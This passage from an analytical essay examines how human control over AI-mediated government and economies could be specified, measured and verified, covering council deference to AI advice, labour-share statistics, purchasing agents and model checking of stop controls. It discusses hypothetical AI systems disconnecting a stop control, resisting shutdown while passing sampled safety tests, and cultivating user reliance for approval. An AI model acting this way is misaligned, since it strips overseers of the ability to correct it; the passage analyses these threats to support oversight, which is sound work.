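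Some organisations welcome this shift. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, produced with the technology company TCS, claims that firms get better results when AI generates sets of options instead of a single recommendation. Managers then focus more on designing decisions than on making them, and must decide when staff may override the AI. The claim comes from companies, where owners can usually agree on what counts as a better result, so it may not apply to a state.

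AI can also influence the agenda earlier, by affecting which citizens officials hear from. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes institutions as systems that take in demands from society, process them and report back. Writing a comment on a proposed regulation used to take effort, which kept the number of comments manageable. One person can now use AI to produce thousands of plausible, distinct comments. Agencies often have a legal duty to process them, and may use AI to sort them. The sorting system then helps determine whose comments officials consider, even if nobody has given it authority over the regulation.

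### Members who follow advice

So far we have assumed that the members make up their own minds, but the voting rule counts votes regardless of how members arrive at them. If three of the five members always vote as the same AI system recommends, that system determines every decision, and the council has in practice reached the terminal state, even though the formal metrics would still show ten all-human coalitions.

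Advice can strongly influence a council even when no member follows it blindly. Suppose each of the five members votes with the recommendation on 80% of questions and against it on the rest, independently of the others. The council then adopts the recommendation 94% of the time, so its decisions show much less disagreement with the advice than any one member's votes do.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to sometimes accept members of a group deferring to the same adviser. If five members are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all copy an adviser that is right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time. But if the adviser is right 90% of the time, copying it gives better decisions than voting independently. A specification of human control that forbade this kind of deference would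 sometimes make decisions worse, and its supporters should acknowledge this.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that widespread reliance on AI advice would leave enough independence. They argue that the usual methods of training language models narrow the range of ideas the models express, so people who use the same model tend to produce similar arguments. Because these conversations are private, a shared bias is also harder to contest in public than an error in a newspaper. They accept that assistants could instead adapt to each user and reinforce what that person already believes, and they consider it hard to predict which effect will dominate. Shared advice moves power towards the system that gives it and whoever shaped that system, while reinforcement leaves the members decisive but makes them harder to persuade.

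Officials may also be unable to judge what they approve. According to *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026), the human reviewer often comes at the end of a chain in which the system's objectives and constraints have already shaped the result. One of Santoro's examples is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system calculates risk scores that help officials screen child welfare cases. The use of a score doesn't show that it settles the decision. But if an official can't tell sound drafts from unsound ones and rejects 5% of all drafts as a precaution, she will stop only about 5% of the unsound ones, so her formal veto protects the public very little.

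This kind of weakness could grow over time. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while power moves to AI systems. In this future, institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive delay, use it less, and lose the experts who could challenge the systems. Attention moves to visible crises, preventive work loses staff, and the values built into AI systems fall behind those of the public.

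In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to an irreversible level within 15 to 20 years. With both procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, this takes 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not forecasts about any actual government. Another possible specification, based on this model, is that an institution's capacity for judgement must never fall below a set minimum, but an auditor would first need a way to measure that capacity in a real ministry. Sahoo also proposes protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on high-impact choices even when that is slower. A checker could confirm that people deliberated, but perhaps not that the deliberation made any difference.

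Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a related conclusion through a different argument. In their economic model, people must combine general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of their own circumstances to make good decisions. Accurate AI agents give individuals less reason to learn, but the shared knowledge depends on individual learning. According to Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the research, moderately accurate AI can help overall, while very accurate agents can do net harm, and there may be a tipping point.

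The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it models learning in a community, not the work of a parliament. If its mechanism also applies to officials, a policy of delegating more as AI becomes more accurate would gradually remove the knowledge officials need to take decisions back. The policy could score better and better on periodic accuracy tests while this was happening.

### What data could reveal who is decisive?

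Formal decisiveness is easier to assess, because the auditor can read it from constitutions, statutes and standing orders. Effective decisiveness requires evidence about what people do. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often officials override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how much the AI is authorized to decide. He cares most about trends, since each act of delegation may be reasonable even if thousands together leave no human really deciding anything.

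Each of these signs is useful, but override rates are easy to misread. Suppose officials in two ministries each override 2% of the AI's recommendations. In the first ministry, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the officials catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch only a fifth of its mistakes. The override rates are the same, but only the first ministry has effective oversight. Review time is easier to interpret at the extremes. An official who approves 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is rarely enough for an independent judgement.

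Voting records have a similar weakness. If three members always vote alike, the record can't show whether one leads the others, whether all three follow the same AI system, or whether they simply agree. An auditor could learn more by changing something and observing the effect:

- Ask members to record a provisional decision on a random sample of cases before they see the AI's advice, and count how many then change their minds.
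- Plant known errors in a sample of recommendations, and intercept them before they affect anyone.
- Track how many options on the ballot came from people, and review a random sample of those that the AI left out.
- Run a department without its AI systems for a short period to see which decisions it can still make.

These tests would be imperfect. Members may change their minds because the advice contains a good argument, which is not a loss of control. Officials who expect planted errors will probably read more carefully while the testing lasts, so the test would overstate their usual vigilance. Running a department without AI could harm the people who depend on it. Still, this last test comes closest to Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

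### Do formal vetoes still matter in a crisis?

A defender of formal authority could reply that control depends on who can decide when it becomes necessary. A council that follows AI advice on 94% of routine questions may still reject it when something goes badly wrong, and its members can do so at the next meeting without any AI system's consent. If AI systems held three of the five seats, the two human members would first have to persuade one of them. Limiting AI systems to advice would therefore remove one of Boudreaux's three obstacles to reversal, the need for the AI's agreement, but would leave lost skills and the cost of removal.

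This reply has some historical support. The Dutch government once used automated systems, with minimal human intervention, to monitor welfare benefits. As Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recounts, the experiment led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Formal accountability had an effect, but only after thousands of families had suffered. The accusations were also a visible injustice with identifiable victims, whereas a slow narrowing of the options that reach ministers might never produce such a crisis.

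People may also want to delegate. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 45.4% of respondents chose AI assistance for everyday administrative decisions and 27.2% chose human assistance. For decisions about spending local taxes or resources, the figures were 47.8% and 28.0%. The organisation distinguishes AI that strengthens people's agency from AI that fully replaces human decision-making, which it calls "democratic surrender". A specification meant to protect people's control would override many of their choices if it banned all deference to AI.

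It seems better to protect people's ability to stop deferring to AI systems. For each important class of public decisions, the law could require that some all-human coalition be able to add options, decide between them and remove AI systems from the process. An auditor could check whether the voting rules and procedures give a coalition these powers. The state would also have to show, through regular exercises, that the coalition's members could understand the issues and carry out a decision without the AI's help. A proof about the voting rule can't establish that, and a successful exercise is evidence only about the people and systems in place at the time.

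## Can human influence over an economy be specified?

An auditor cannot work out from statutes who is decisive in an economy. People act on an economy in at least four ways: they work (and can refuse to), spend, own companies and land, and tax and regulate through the state. A strike may change wages, a boycott may change what a shop sells, and a planning law may change what anyone can build. A specification has to define which of these actions count as influence, and over which effects.

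Kulveit and colleagues point out that people also influence the economy without intending to. For example, millions of people buying coffee keep farmers growing the beans. Their jobs give them income to spend and the option of withholding their labor, and they may lose both if AI can do their work.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues define relative economic disempowerment as people keeping or gaining wealth while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

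Suppose final demand, meaning everything sold to its final user, is 100 after adjusting for inflation, and people direct all of it. Some years later, it has grown to 400. People direct 120 and consume what they buy, while AI systems direct the other 280, perhaps towards data centres and the machines that build them. Human consumption has risen by 20%, but the share of demand that people direct has fallen to 30%. This outcome would satisfy a specification that only set a minimum level of consumption.

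*Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls a similar outcome a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while human control disappears. (*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects markets to drift towards it unless societies build shared ways to verify what AI systems do and make someone liable for the results.)

One reason the share can matter even if everyone is 20% better off is that some resources are fixed. Suppose people and AI systems each spend a tenth of their budgets on land. People once had all the land, but now they get 30% because AI systems outbid them for the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition for land, energy and raw materials to be one route from relative to absolute disempowerment. Entertainment might become almost free while housing becomes unaffordable.

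### The human share of labour income

The simplest candidate for a measure is the share of labour income that people receive. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, calls this "human economic power" and defines it as

P = w_h L_h / (w_h L_h + w_AI L_AI)

where L_h and L_AI are the amounts of work that people and AI systems do, and w_h and w_AI are their wages. (The AI's "wage" goes to whoever owns it.) The total amount of work is fixed at 1. Stiefenhofer then assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, while AI wages rise towards a limit w∞:

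w_h = w₀ e^(−λL_AI) and w_AI = w∞ (1 − e^(−λL_AI))

With any positive wages, P is 1 if AI does none of the work and 0 if it does all of it, so the exponential only affects the values in between. (The paper says that P is a small positive number when AI does all the work, and that it approaches zero as λ grows, but its formula gives exactly 0.) If w₀ and w∞ are both 1 and AI does half of the work, people receive 61% of labour income when λ is 1 and 8% when λ is 5. Stiefenhofer doesn't estimate λ from data, so the accelerating collapse that the paper describes as mathematically inevitable is an assumption.

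The paper's own model of production implies the opposite. It uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in which output is a product of powers of the inputs. If β₁ and β₂ are the exponents on human and AI labour, competitive wages give people a constant share of total labour income, β₁/(β₁ + β₂), however much AI labour there is. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.2, that share is always two-thirds, and adding AI labour raises human wages. The human share can collapse only if β₁ falls or if the model uses a different formula, in which AI replaces people more easily.

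P can rise as AI gets cheaper, which is a worse problem for a measure of control. Stiefenhofer expects w∞ to approach zero. With λ at 5 and AI still doing half of the work, lowering w∞ from 1 to 0.01 raises people's share of labour income from 8% to 90%. If AI became almost free to employ, an auditor using this formula would conclude that people had regained most of their economic power.

### What the official figures show

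Statisticians usually calculate labour's share of total output, which avoids this flaw because output includes profits and rents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 53.0% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows that the share fell 1.6% from a year earlier, or about 0.9 percentage points.

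AI doesn't explain all of the fall in the labour share. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that the share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, so much of the decline came before current AI systems. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) reviews the usual explanations: rich countries moved labour-intensive work abroad, and sales shifted towards "superstar" firms, which charge high markups and pay out less of their revenue in wages. Globally, the share fell less, by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, according to International Labour Organization figures in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024).

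The best peer-reviewed estimate of AI's own effect on the labour share is small. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) uses data going back to 2000 and finds that each doubling of AI innovation in a region lowers the labour share by 0.5% to 1.6%. It puts the potential effect of AI alone at a fall of 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points from an average share of 52%. Most of that period came before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the next decade.

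The figures are also less precise than they look. In September 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter. Its later growth figures imply that the annual revision raised this to about 53.3%, a change more than half the size of the past year's fall. The Bureau can't observe what self-employed people earn from their labour, so it assumes they earn the same per hour as employees. Kulveit and colleagues use a different data set, which covers the whole economy, and describe the American share as having stayed near 60% for over a century.

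Pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in AI capital raises real wages but lowers labour's share by about 1%, because output grows faster than pay. The recent American figures fit this pattern, whatever the cause. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year in which the labour share fell 1.6%.

The share might give no early warning at all. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which some firms employ only people and others only machines. A small improvement in AI can make the human firms uncompetitive all at once, so the share may hold steady and then drop suddenly.

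### Who places the orders?

Suppose that everyone in the earlier economy, where people direct 120 of 400, now has an AI purchasing agent that chooses and orders what it predicts its owner will accept. People could change the settings, but hardly anyone does. Households still pay for 120 of goods and receive them, so national accountants would record the same consumption, output and labour share as before, even though people no longer decide what the 120 buys.

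Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that an agent can never have a complete description of what its owner wants, so it will sometimes choose differently than its owner would. Prices still reflect what people want if no buyer is large enough to affect them and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. But if millions of agents run on the same model and that model favours one marketplace, the errors add up and producers receive false information about demand.

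Economists usually defend markets with the first welfare theorem, which holds that, under certain assumptions, a competitive market leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that this is still true if every AI system is only a tool. Once AI systems choose for people or shape what they want, the paper adds, the theorem also needs conditions on how people form their preferences and delegate decisions.

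Better accounting could help a little. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. The last of these would have risen by 120 in the example, but it would have risen just as much if every agent had bought what its owner would have chosen and changed its orders as soon as she changed her mind. The relative size of spending on AI is also a weak warning sign because, in the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), it rises more and more slowly as AI replaces labour.

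### Would production change if people wanted something else?

A stronger specification would require production to respond to human preferences. If people came to want fewer cars and more bicycles, firms should change what they make to match, whoever places the orders.

An input–output model, which economists use to trace how industries supply one another, can express this. Let f be the list of final orders for each product, x the total output of each industry, and A a table of how much of each product every industry needs per unit of output. Then x = Ax + f, which gives

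x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the orders themselves, the inputs needed to fill them, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Now let D be a table of how much the orders for each product change when people's desired purchases of each product change by one unit. The response of production to preferences is

R = (I − A)⁻¹ D

Suppose a unit of car production needs 0.5 units of steel and a unit of bicycle production needs 0.2. People want to move 10 units of spending from cars to bicycles. If orders change by the full 10 units, car output falls by 10, bicycle output rises by 10, and steel output falls by 3. If purchasing agents pass on only a tenth of the change, car output falls by 1, bicycle output rises by 1, and steel output falls by 0.3. Before preferences changed, the two economies had the same x, f and A and differed only in D, which doesn't appear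 in the national accounts.

Estimating D needs causal evidence, because production can match preferences without being caused by them. If agents order oat milk for everyone and people get used to it, a survey a year later will find that households are buying what they like. An auditor could instead ask a random sample of households to give their agents new instructions, then compare their orders with those of other households. But one household's order doesn't affect prices or use up a factory's capacity, so this experiment would miss what happens when many people's wishes change together. If everyone wanted more bicycles at once, for example, AI systems might outbid bicycle makers for the steel. To estimate that effect, economists would need shocks that change many people's wishes, such as sudden news that a food is unsafe. They would also have to repeat the estimate as technology changed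 A.

Responsiveness is related to empowerment, but an economy can score high on empowerment and low on responsiveness. Suppose people's collective preferences are a signal, firms' production is the output of a noisy channel, and the signal has 15 times the power of the noise. The formula used earlier for coupled pendulums then gives a capacity of 2 bits. If only a tenth of each change in preferences reaches production, the signal's power falls to a hundredth and the capacity to 0.1 bits. But as with the hidden shift in the permit office, the capacity would stay at 2 bits if the economy built cars whenever people wanted bicycles and vice versa. R would detect the swap because it records which product responds.

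R has other problems. A single consumer has almost no effect on national output, so the measure makes sense only for groups, and someone must choose which groups. It also gives more weight to rich people's wishes. Full responsiveness is not always desirable either, since a society may have good reasons to stop producers from meeting demand for leaded petrol.

### Formal and real authority in firms

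Company owners, like consumers, are supposed to direct production. They have the right to decide, but they may not actually do so. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

In their model, an owner and a manager each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. An informed owner chooses the project she prefers. If only the manager is informed, the owner approves the manager's proposal, provided their interests are similar enough. Suppose the owner is informed 20% of the time and the manager 90%. The manager then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of decisions, although the owner could overrule any of them.

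If the manager is an AI system, improving it can further reduce the owner's real authority. Suppose a good project is worth 1 to her, and the AI's proposals are what she would have wanted nine times out of ten. If the AI is informed half the time, being informed herself is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to her. If the AI is always informed, being informed herself is worth only 0.1, so she has much less reason to investigate.

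This need not be a loss, because the owner gets good projects with less effort. If she changes her mind about what the firm should do and the AI follows, the firm still responds to her even though she examines nothing. The danger is that the AI continues as before after she changes her mind, and she doesn't notice because she has stopped investigating. Requiring responsiveness therefore seems better than requiring real authority, which would force people to study decisions they are happy to delegate.

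### Is ownership enough?

Perhaps people keep enough influence over an economy as long as they own the AI systems. The income from AI labour would still be human income, and an owner could sell her shares or replace the management. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through human-owned companies. In reply to the worry about gradual disempowerment, it notes that an owner would be reluctant to let the company's assets serve the AI's private goals. If ownership is too concentrated, governments can spread it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) takes inequality in wealth and in the returns on it as given, but observes that policy can change both.

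A fully automated economy could also have human purchases built into its objective. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes one that maximises consumption weighted by the prices people will pay. Goods that people never buy, such as engines for cars or computing for AI, have value in this objective only as inputs to things people do buy. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich had shown how such a plan can match a market. No small change would improve the plan if and only if there are internal prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. McAllester compares purchases to votes, and thinks they would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

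This is a coherent specification, but it assumes purchases reflect what people want, and that assumption fails with the default purchasing agents. McAllester leaves open whether such an economy would stay aligned with people as it evolved. A model by Ely and Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh summarise, shows how a market could fail. In the model, AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If buyers can't reliably identify the machines that copy themselves too readily, those machines take over and human consumption falls to zero.

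Taxation is the other main remedy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, give a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε reflects how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxes. With ε at 0.5, a drop in labour's share from 60% to 10% lowers the maximum from 46% of GDP to about 10%. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the text that AI models process and produce. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, not where companies host it, so countries without large data centres would benefit too.

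The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues also limit their proposal to a stage at which people remain the main consumers, which the example economy has passed because AI systems direct 70% of demand. A broader tax that transferred to people half of the 280 that AI systems direct would raise people's spending to 260, or 65% of the total. This would increase their influence only if production responded to what they wanted to buy.

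### The lesson of rentier states

Redistribution also depends on the government being willing to continue it. "Rentier states" are countries whose governments are funded largely by income from resources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments need their citizens less and can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state funded by taxes from AI would be in a similar position. Economic leverage would have shifted to the government from the people who depended on its payments.

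Irwin and colleagues use the same comparison, but claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. The comparison is more useful without this claim, because it shows that people can live comfortably and still have little say in how their country is run.

Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive a large income from rents if they are already strong when it arrives. But AI could be harder for them to withstand than oil, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work too.

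Property rights offer limited protection because they also depend on the state to enforce them. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work could tax away or seize their shares. Ownership and redistribution can keep people in control only if people also control the government that guarantees them. In the example, the extra 140 would give people lasting influence only if they could vote against the government that pays it and still receive it.

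## What can be proved about human influence, and what can only be monitored?

The claim that people could vote a government out and still receive their payments is about what people could do, so no record of past elections can settle it. An auditor could try to prove it from a model of the constitution, the treasury and the AI systems that run them. The proof would cover situations that never occur, but only those the model includes. Monitoring real elections and payments doesn't require a model, but it can only show what happens when people try something.

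### Searching every future in a model

Model checkers explore a finite model of a system. Suppose the permit office has three states: direct service, an assistant with a working stop control, and an assistant with a disconnected one. At each step, the residents either press the control or leave it alone, and the assistant either carries on or disconnects it. If the residents press the control in the same step that the assistant disconnects it, the press takes effect first.

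The requirement to check is that the residents can always force a return to direct service. Branching-time logic can express that a return is possible, but not who can bring it about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express both. As Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, explain, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that team A has a collective strategy to enforce φ, whatever everyone else does. The condition φ can concern the next step (written ○), every step from now on (□), or something that happens eventually (◇). With R for the residents, the requirement becomes

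⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ □ ⟨⟨R⟩⟩ ◇ direct

The inner part, ⟨⟨R⟩⟩◇direct, means the residents can force a return. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty team, so the outer part means the residents keep this ability whatever anyone does, themselves included.

The checker evaluates the inner part by working backwards. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) traces the method to the original ATL paper by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman:

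1. Start with the states in which direct service is already running.
2. Add every state from which the residents have an action that leads into the set, whatever the assistant does.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Step 2 adds the state with the working control. It doesn't add the state with the disconnected control, because nothing the residents do there is sure to help. The assistant can cut the wire while nobody is pressing the control, so the checker finds a reachable state outside the set and the requirement fails.

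The same office meets a weaker requirement, ⟨⟨R⟩⟩□⟨⟨R⟩⟩◇direct, because residents who press in time can keep their ability to return. The difference matters for gradual disempowerment, in which people may not notice that they need to act. The stronger formula protects careless residents too, but it also rules out giving up control permanently, which some would see as the residents' right.

Suppose that direct service also returns whenever two residents pull a lever together. The state with the disconnected control then passes for the pair but for neither resident alone. Coalition logic, a close relative of ATL, describes what each team can force in a single step. Strategy logic is more expressive because its formulas can name strategies and vary them separately. For example, it can express that for each of four ways the office might shift permits, some button produces permit A. No single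 button works for all four, so this is weaker than the claim that the resident can force A. Software for checking strategy logic includes MCMAS-SLK, which *Quantified CTL with imperfect information* (2016) cites.

### Influence that no AI behaviour can remove

Whether the resident can ensure that she gets permit B at the next step, written ⟨⟨resident⟩⟩○B, depends on how the modeller represents the assistant. The formula is true if the modeller makes faithful relaying a fixed rule for the assistant. If the assistant is instead a player that may issue any permit, the formula is false, and the resident can rely only on the stop control.

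The table shows what each office is worth to her per day if the right permit is worth 1 and stopping the assistant subtracts 0.2 each day. As before, she wants A on 90% of days. The middle column gives the value if she presses the labelled button and doesn't use the stop control.

| Office | Under the assistant's present rule | Whatever the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful relay | 1 | 0.8 |
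| Always A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Noisy relay | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Hidden shift, she trusts the labels | 0 | 0.8 |
| Faithful relay, stop control disconnected | 1 | 0 |

The resident in the last row gets perfect service but can't secure any of it. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination is about people in her position. A kind master may never interfere with his slave, but Pettit would still call the slave unfree, because the master could interfere at will.

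Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns this idea into a formula for an AI that only gives advice. A person's power is the family of values

W(u) = max over her policies of min over the AI's messages of V(u)

with one value for every utility u she might have. V(u) is the total value she receives. The minimum covers messages that the AI would never send, and Oberman adopts it explicitly as a normative commitment in Pettit's sense. The right-hand column of the table is the same calculation for an assistant that issues permits.

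Pettit objects only to arbitrary power. If a council that answers to the residents can inspect and replace the assistant's rule, a worst case that ignores the council overstates how much the assistant dominates the residents. So someone still has to decide which AI behaviours the worst case should cover.

### What does checking cost?

When every player can see the whole state, a checker can evaluate an ATL formula in time polynomial in the size of the model. But the model grows exponentially with the number of components. Forty offices with three states each have about 10¹⁹ combined states, and a checker that examined a billion of them per second would need almost 400 years. Checkers can often avoid examining every state individually by exploiting symmetry or storing large sets of states compactly, and if the offices don't affect each other, checking one is enough.

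It is also unrealistic to assume that people have full information. Suppose the office shifts permits by zero, one, two or three places and the resident doesn't know which. Full-information ATL counts her as able to get A, because in each case some button would work. With partial information, her strategy has to choose the same action in situations she can't tell apart. In Dima and Ţiplea's main definition, the strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, so she still counts as able to get A if one button happens to be right. A stricter definition requires it to succeed from every state she can't distinguish from the actual one, and only this version correctly counts her as unable to ensure A.

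Partial information makes checking much harder. If strategies depend only on what the players currently observe, the problem is still decidable, but it is NP-hard even in simple cases. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that allowing a fixed amount of memory leaves the problem in the same complexity class. If players can remember everything they have observed, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model.

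Dima and Ţiplea prove this by turning any computer program into a game. Two overseers, each of whom sees a different signal, play against a third player and must keep the system out of an error state forever. Each overseer must act the same way after histories that look the same to them. Dima and Ţiplea use this constraint to link neighbouring cells of the program's memory, so the overseers can avoid the error state only by simulating the program step by step. They can do this forever exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

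Human oversight of AI looks most like this undecidable case, because several people each see part of what is happening, remember what they saw, and face a system that may see more than they do. But real institutions have limited memory, which makes the problem decidable again, although solving it takes a lot of computation. The undecidability proof also relies on the overseers seeing different things. If they pooled everything they saw before acting, they would in effect be a single overseer, and the proof would no longer apply. A shared incident log could therefore make oversight easier to verify as well as easier to carry out.

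### Certifying an amount of influence

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all probability distributions of a person's actions, so the value for any one distribution is a valid lower bound. This makes "the resident has at least 1 bit" easy to certify within a known model. The developer can search for a good distribution with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and the checker only has to calculate the mutual information for the submitted distribution. For the noisy relay, pressing the four buttons equally often gives 1.15 bits.

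To prove that an AI system's influence stays within a limit, the checker needs an upper bound. Trying out patterns can't provide one, because an untried pattern might give a higher value. Instead, the checker can take any distribution q over outcomes and apply step 2 of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to every action, with q in place of the average results. The largest value, converted to bits, is an upper bound on empowerment. For the noisy relay, if q makes the four permits equally likely, every button gives 1.15 bits. This equals the lower bound, so the value is exact. A badly chosen q gives a valid but uninformative bound. Under the always-A rule, for example, the same q gives 2 bits, while a q that puts all the probability on A gives the correct answer of 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the gap between two such bounds to certify their own calculations.

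Researchers in quantitative information flow, a field of computer security, use similar upper bounds on how much a program reveals about a secret. For example, a password checker that answers only yes or no reveals at most 1 bit per attempt. The same mathematics applies if we treat the resident's choice of button as the secret and the permit as the output, but here we want a large flow.

Probabilistic model checking can check claims such as "the residents can restore direct service within three presses with at least 99.9% probability". The checker calculates the probability under the least favourable AI behaviour the model allows. If each press works 95% of the time and failures are independent, at least one of three presses works 99.99% of the time. But if every failure comes from the same broken wire, the probability stays at 95% however often the residents press.

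Uncertainty about the model affects these claims in different ways:

- One missing action can turn a "yes" in ATL into a "no". Extra options for the AI can only reduce what the residents can force, so the modeller should include every action the AI might have and leave out doubtful actions by the residents.
- Lower bounds on empowerment change gradually. If the auditor knows only that the noisy relay's success rate is between 80% and 90%, with errors spread evenly, equal presses give between 0.96 and 1.37 bits. The office then can't certify a minimum of 1 bit, although it passes on the best estimate.
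- An upper bound on an AI's influence is worthless if the model leaves out a channel, such as private advice to a council member.
- Errors in probabilities accumulate over time. Oberman uses a standard result that if each step's probabilities are wrong by at most κ, the total value is wrong by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, total value ranges from 0 to 100. An error of 0.001 per step can change it by 10, and at 0.01 the proof guarantees nothing.

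### Arbitrary agents and designed systems

An attacker might alter an AI system after its developers have proved something about it. Nayebi shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, for example by disabling its off switch. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P halts. A test that worked on every agent would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

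Nayebi makes an exception for a finite horizon, where the verifier checks only whether the agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps. Nayebi claims that a randomised test can do this in polynomial time and reveal nothing to the verifier about the system except whether it is safe. The theorem requires the probability of misbehaviour to be exactly zero, but the test in the proof simulates many runs and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter. An agent that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would therefore usually pass.

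More sampling would help but could never prove that the failure rate is zero. About three million runs without a failure are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. With a finite horizon, whether the rate is exactly zero is decidable, since a checker could in principle try every sequence of random choices, but a hundred coin tosses already allow about 10³⁰ sequences. An agent that misbehaves only after the horizon would also pass any test of this kind.

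The impossibility result applies to a test that must work for every agent. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever divide by zero, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs never do, because they wrote them with that in mind. A regulator could require developers to supply a proof with each system and refuse any system without one, though this would exclude some safe systems. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions on AI agents, and recommends statistical guarantees and layers of detection and response instead.

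But restricting what surrounds the agent may be enough for a proof. Suppose the assistant's only connection to the permit office is a line that carries permit orders, and the residents' switch cuts its power. We can then use a small model, in which the assistant may send any order at any time, to prove that the residents can always return to direct service. The proof doesn't depend on the assistant's software, so it still holds if someone hacks that software. This is the main practical advantage of treating the AI as a free player.

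Its main weakness is that the assistant may also influence the residents. Oberman models an AI that can only talk, where a person follows its advice on a fraction ε of occasions and otherwise acts on her own. That fraction changes with use:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose ε starts at 5%, with η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. After 20 rounds, ε is about 61%. If bad advice leaves her with nothing, she can then guarantee herself only 39% of the possible value, down from 95%, although she is as free to ignore the advice as she was at the start.

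A certificate based on a single measurement of ε at deployment would miss this. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy for an AI rewarded for approval builds no reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but builds some in sessions of 16. A cap on ε that the AI can't influence would limit the loss, and clearing the AI's memory often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance, though neither would recover value already lost. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it leaves out people who use advice to form better plans of their own. Still, it describes an effect that a proof about switches and wires can't cover and that someone would have to measure in real users.

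### What a log can show

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure for this kind of monitoring, which they call the satisfaction floor. An auditor lists N possible goals and divides the log into periods, such as days. P is the rate at which people attain the goal they are pursuing. To find the chance rate q, the auditor takes the average number of listed goals that come about in a period, intended or not, and divides it by N. The floor is

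P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

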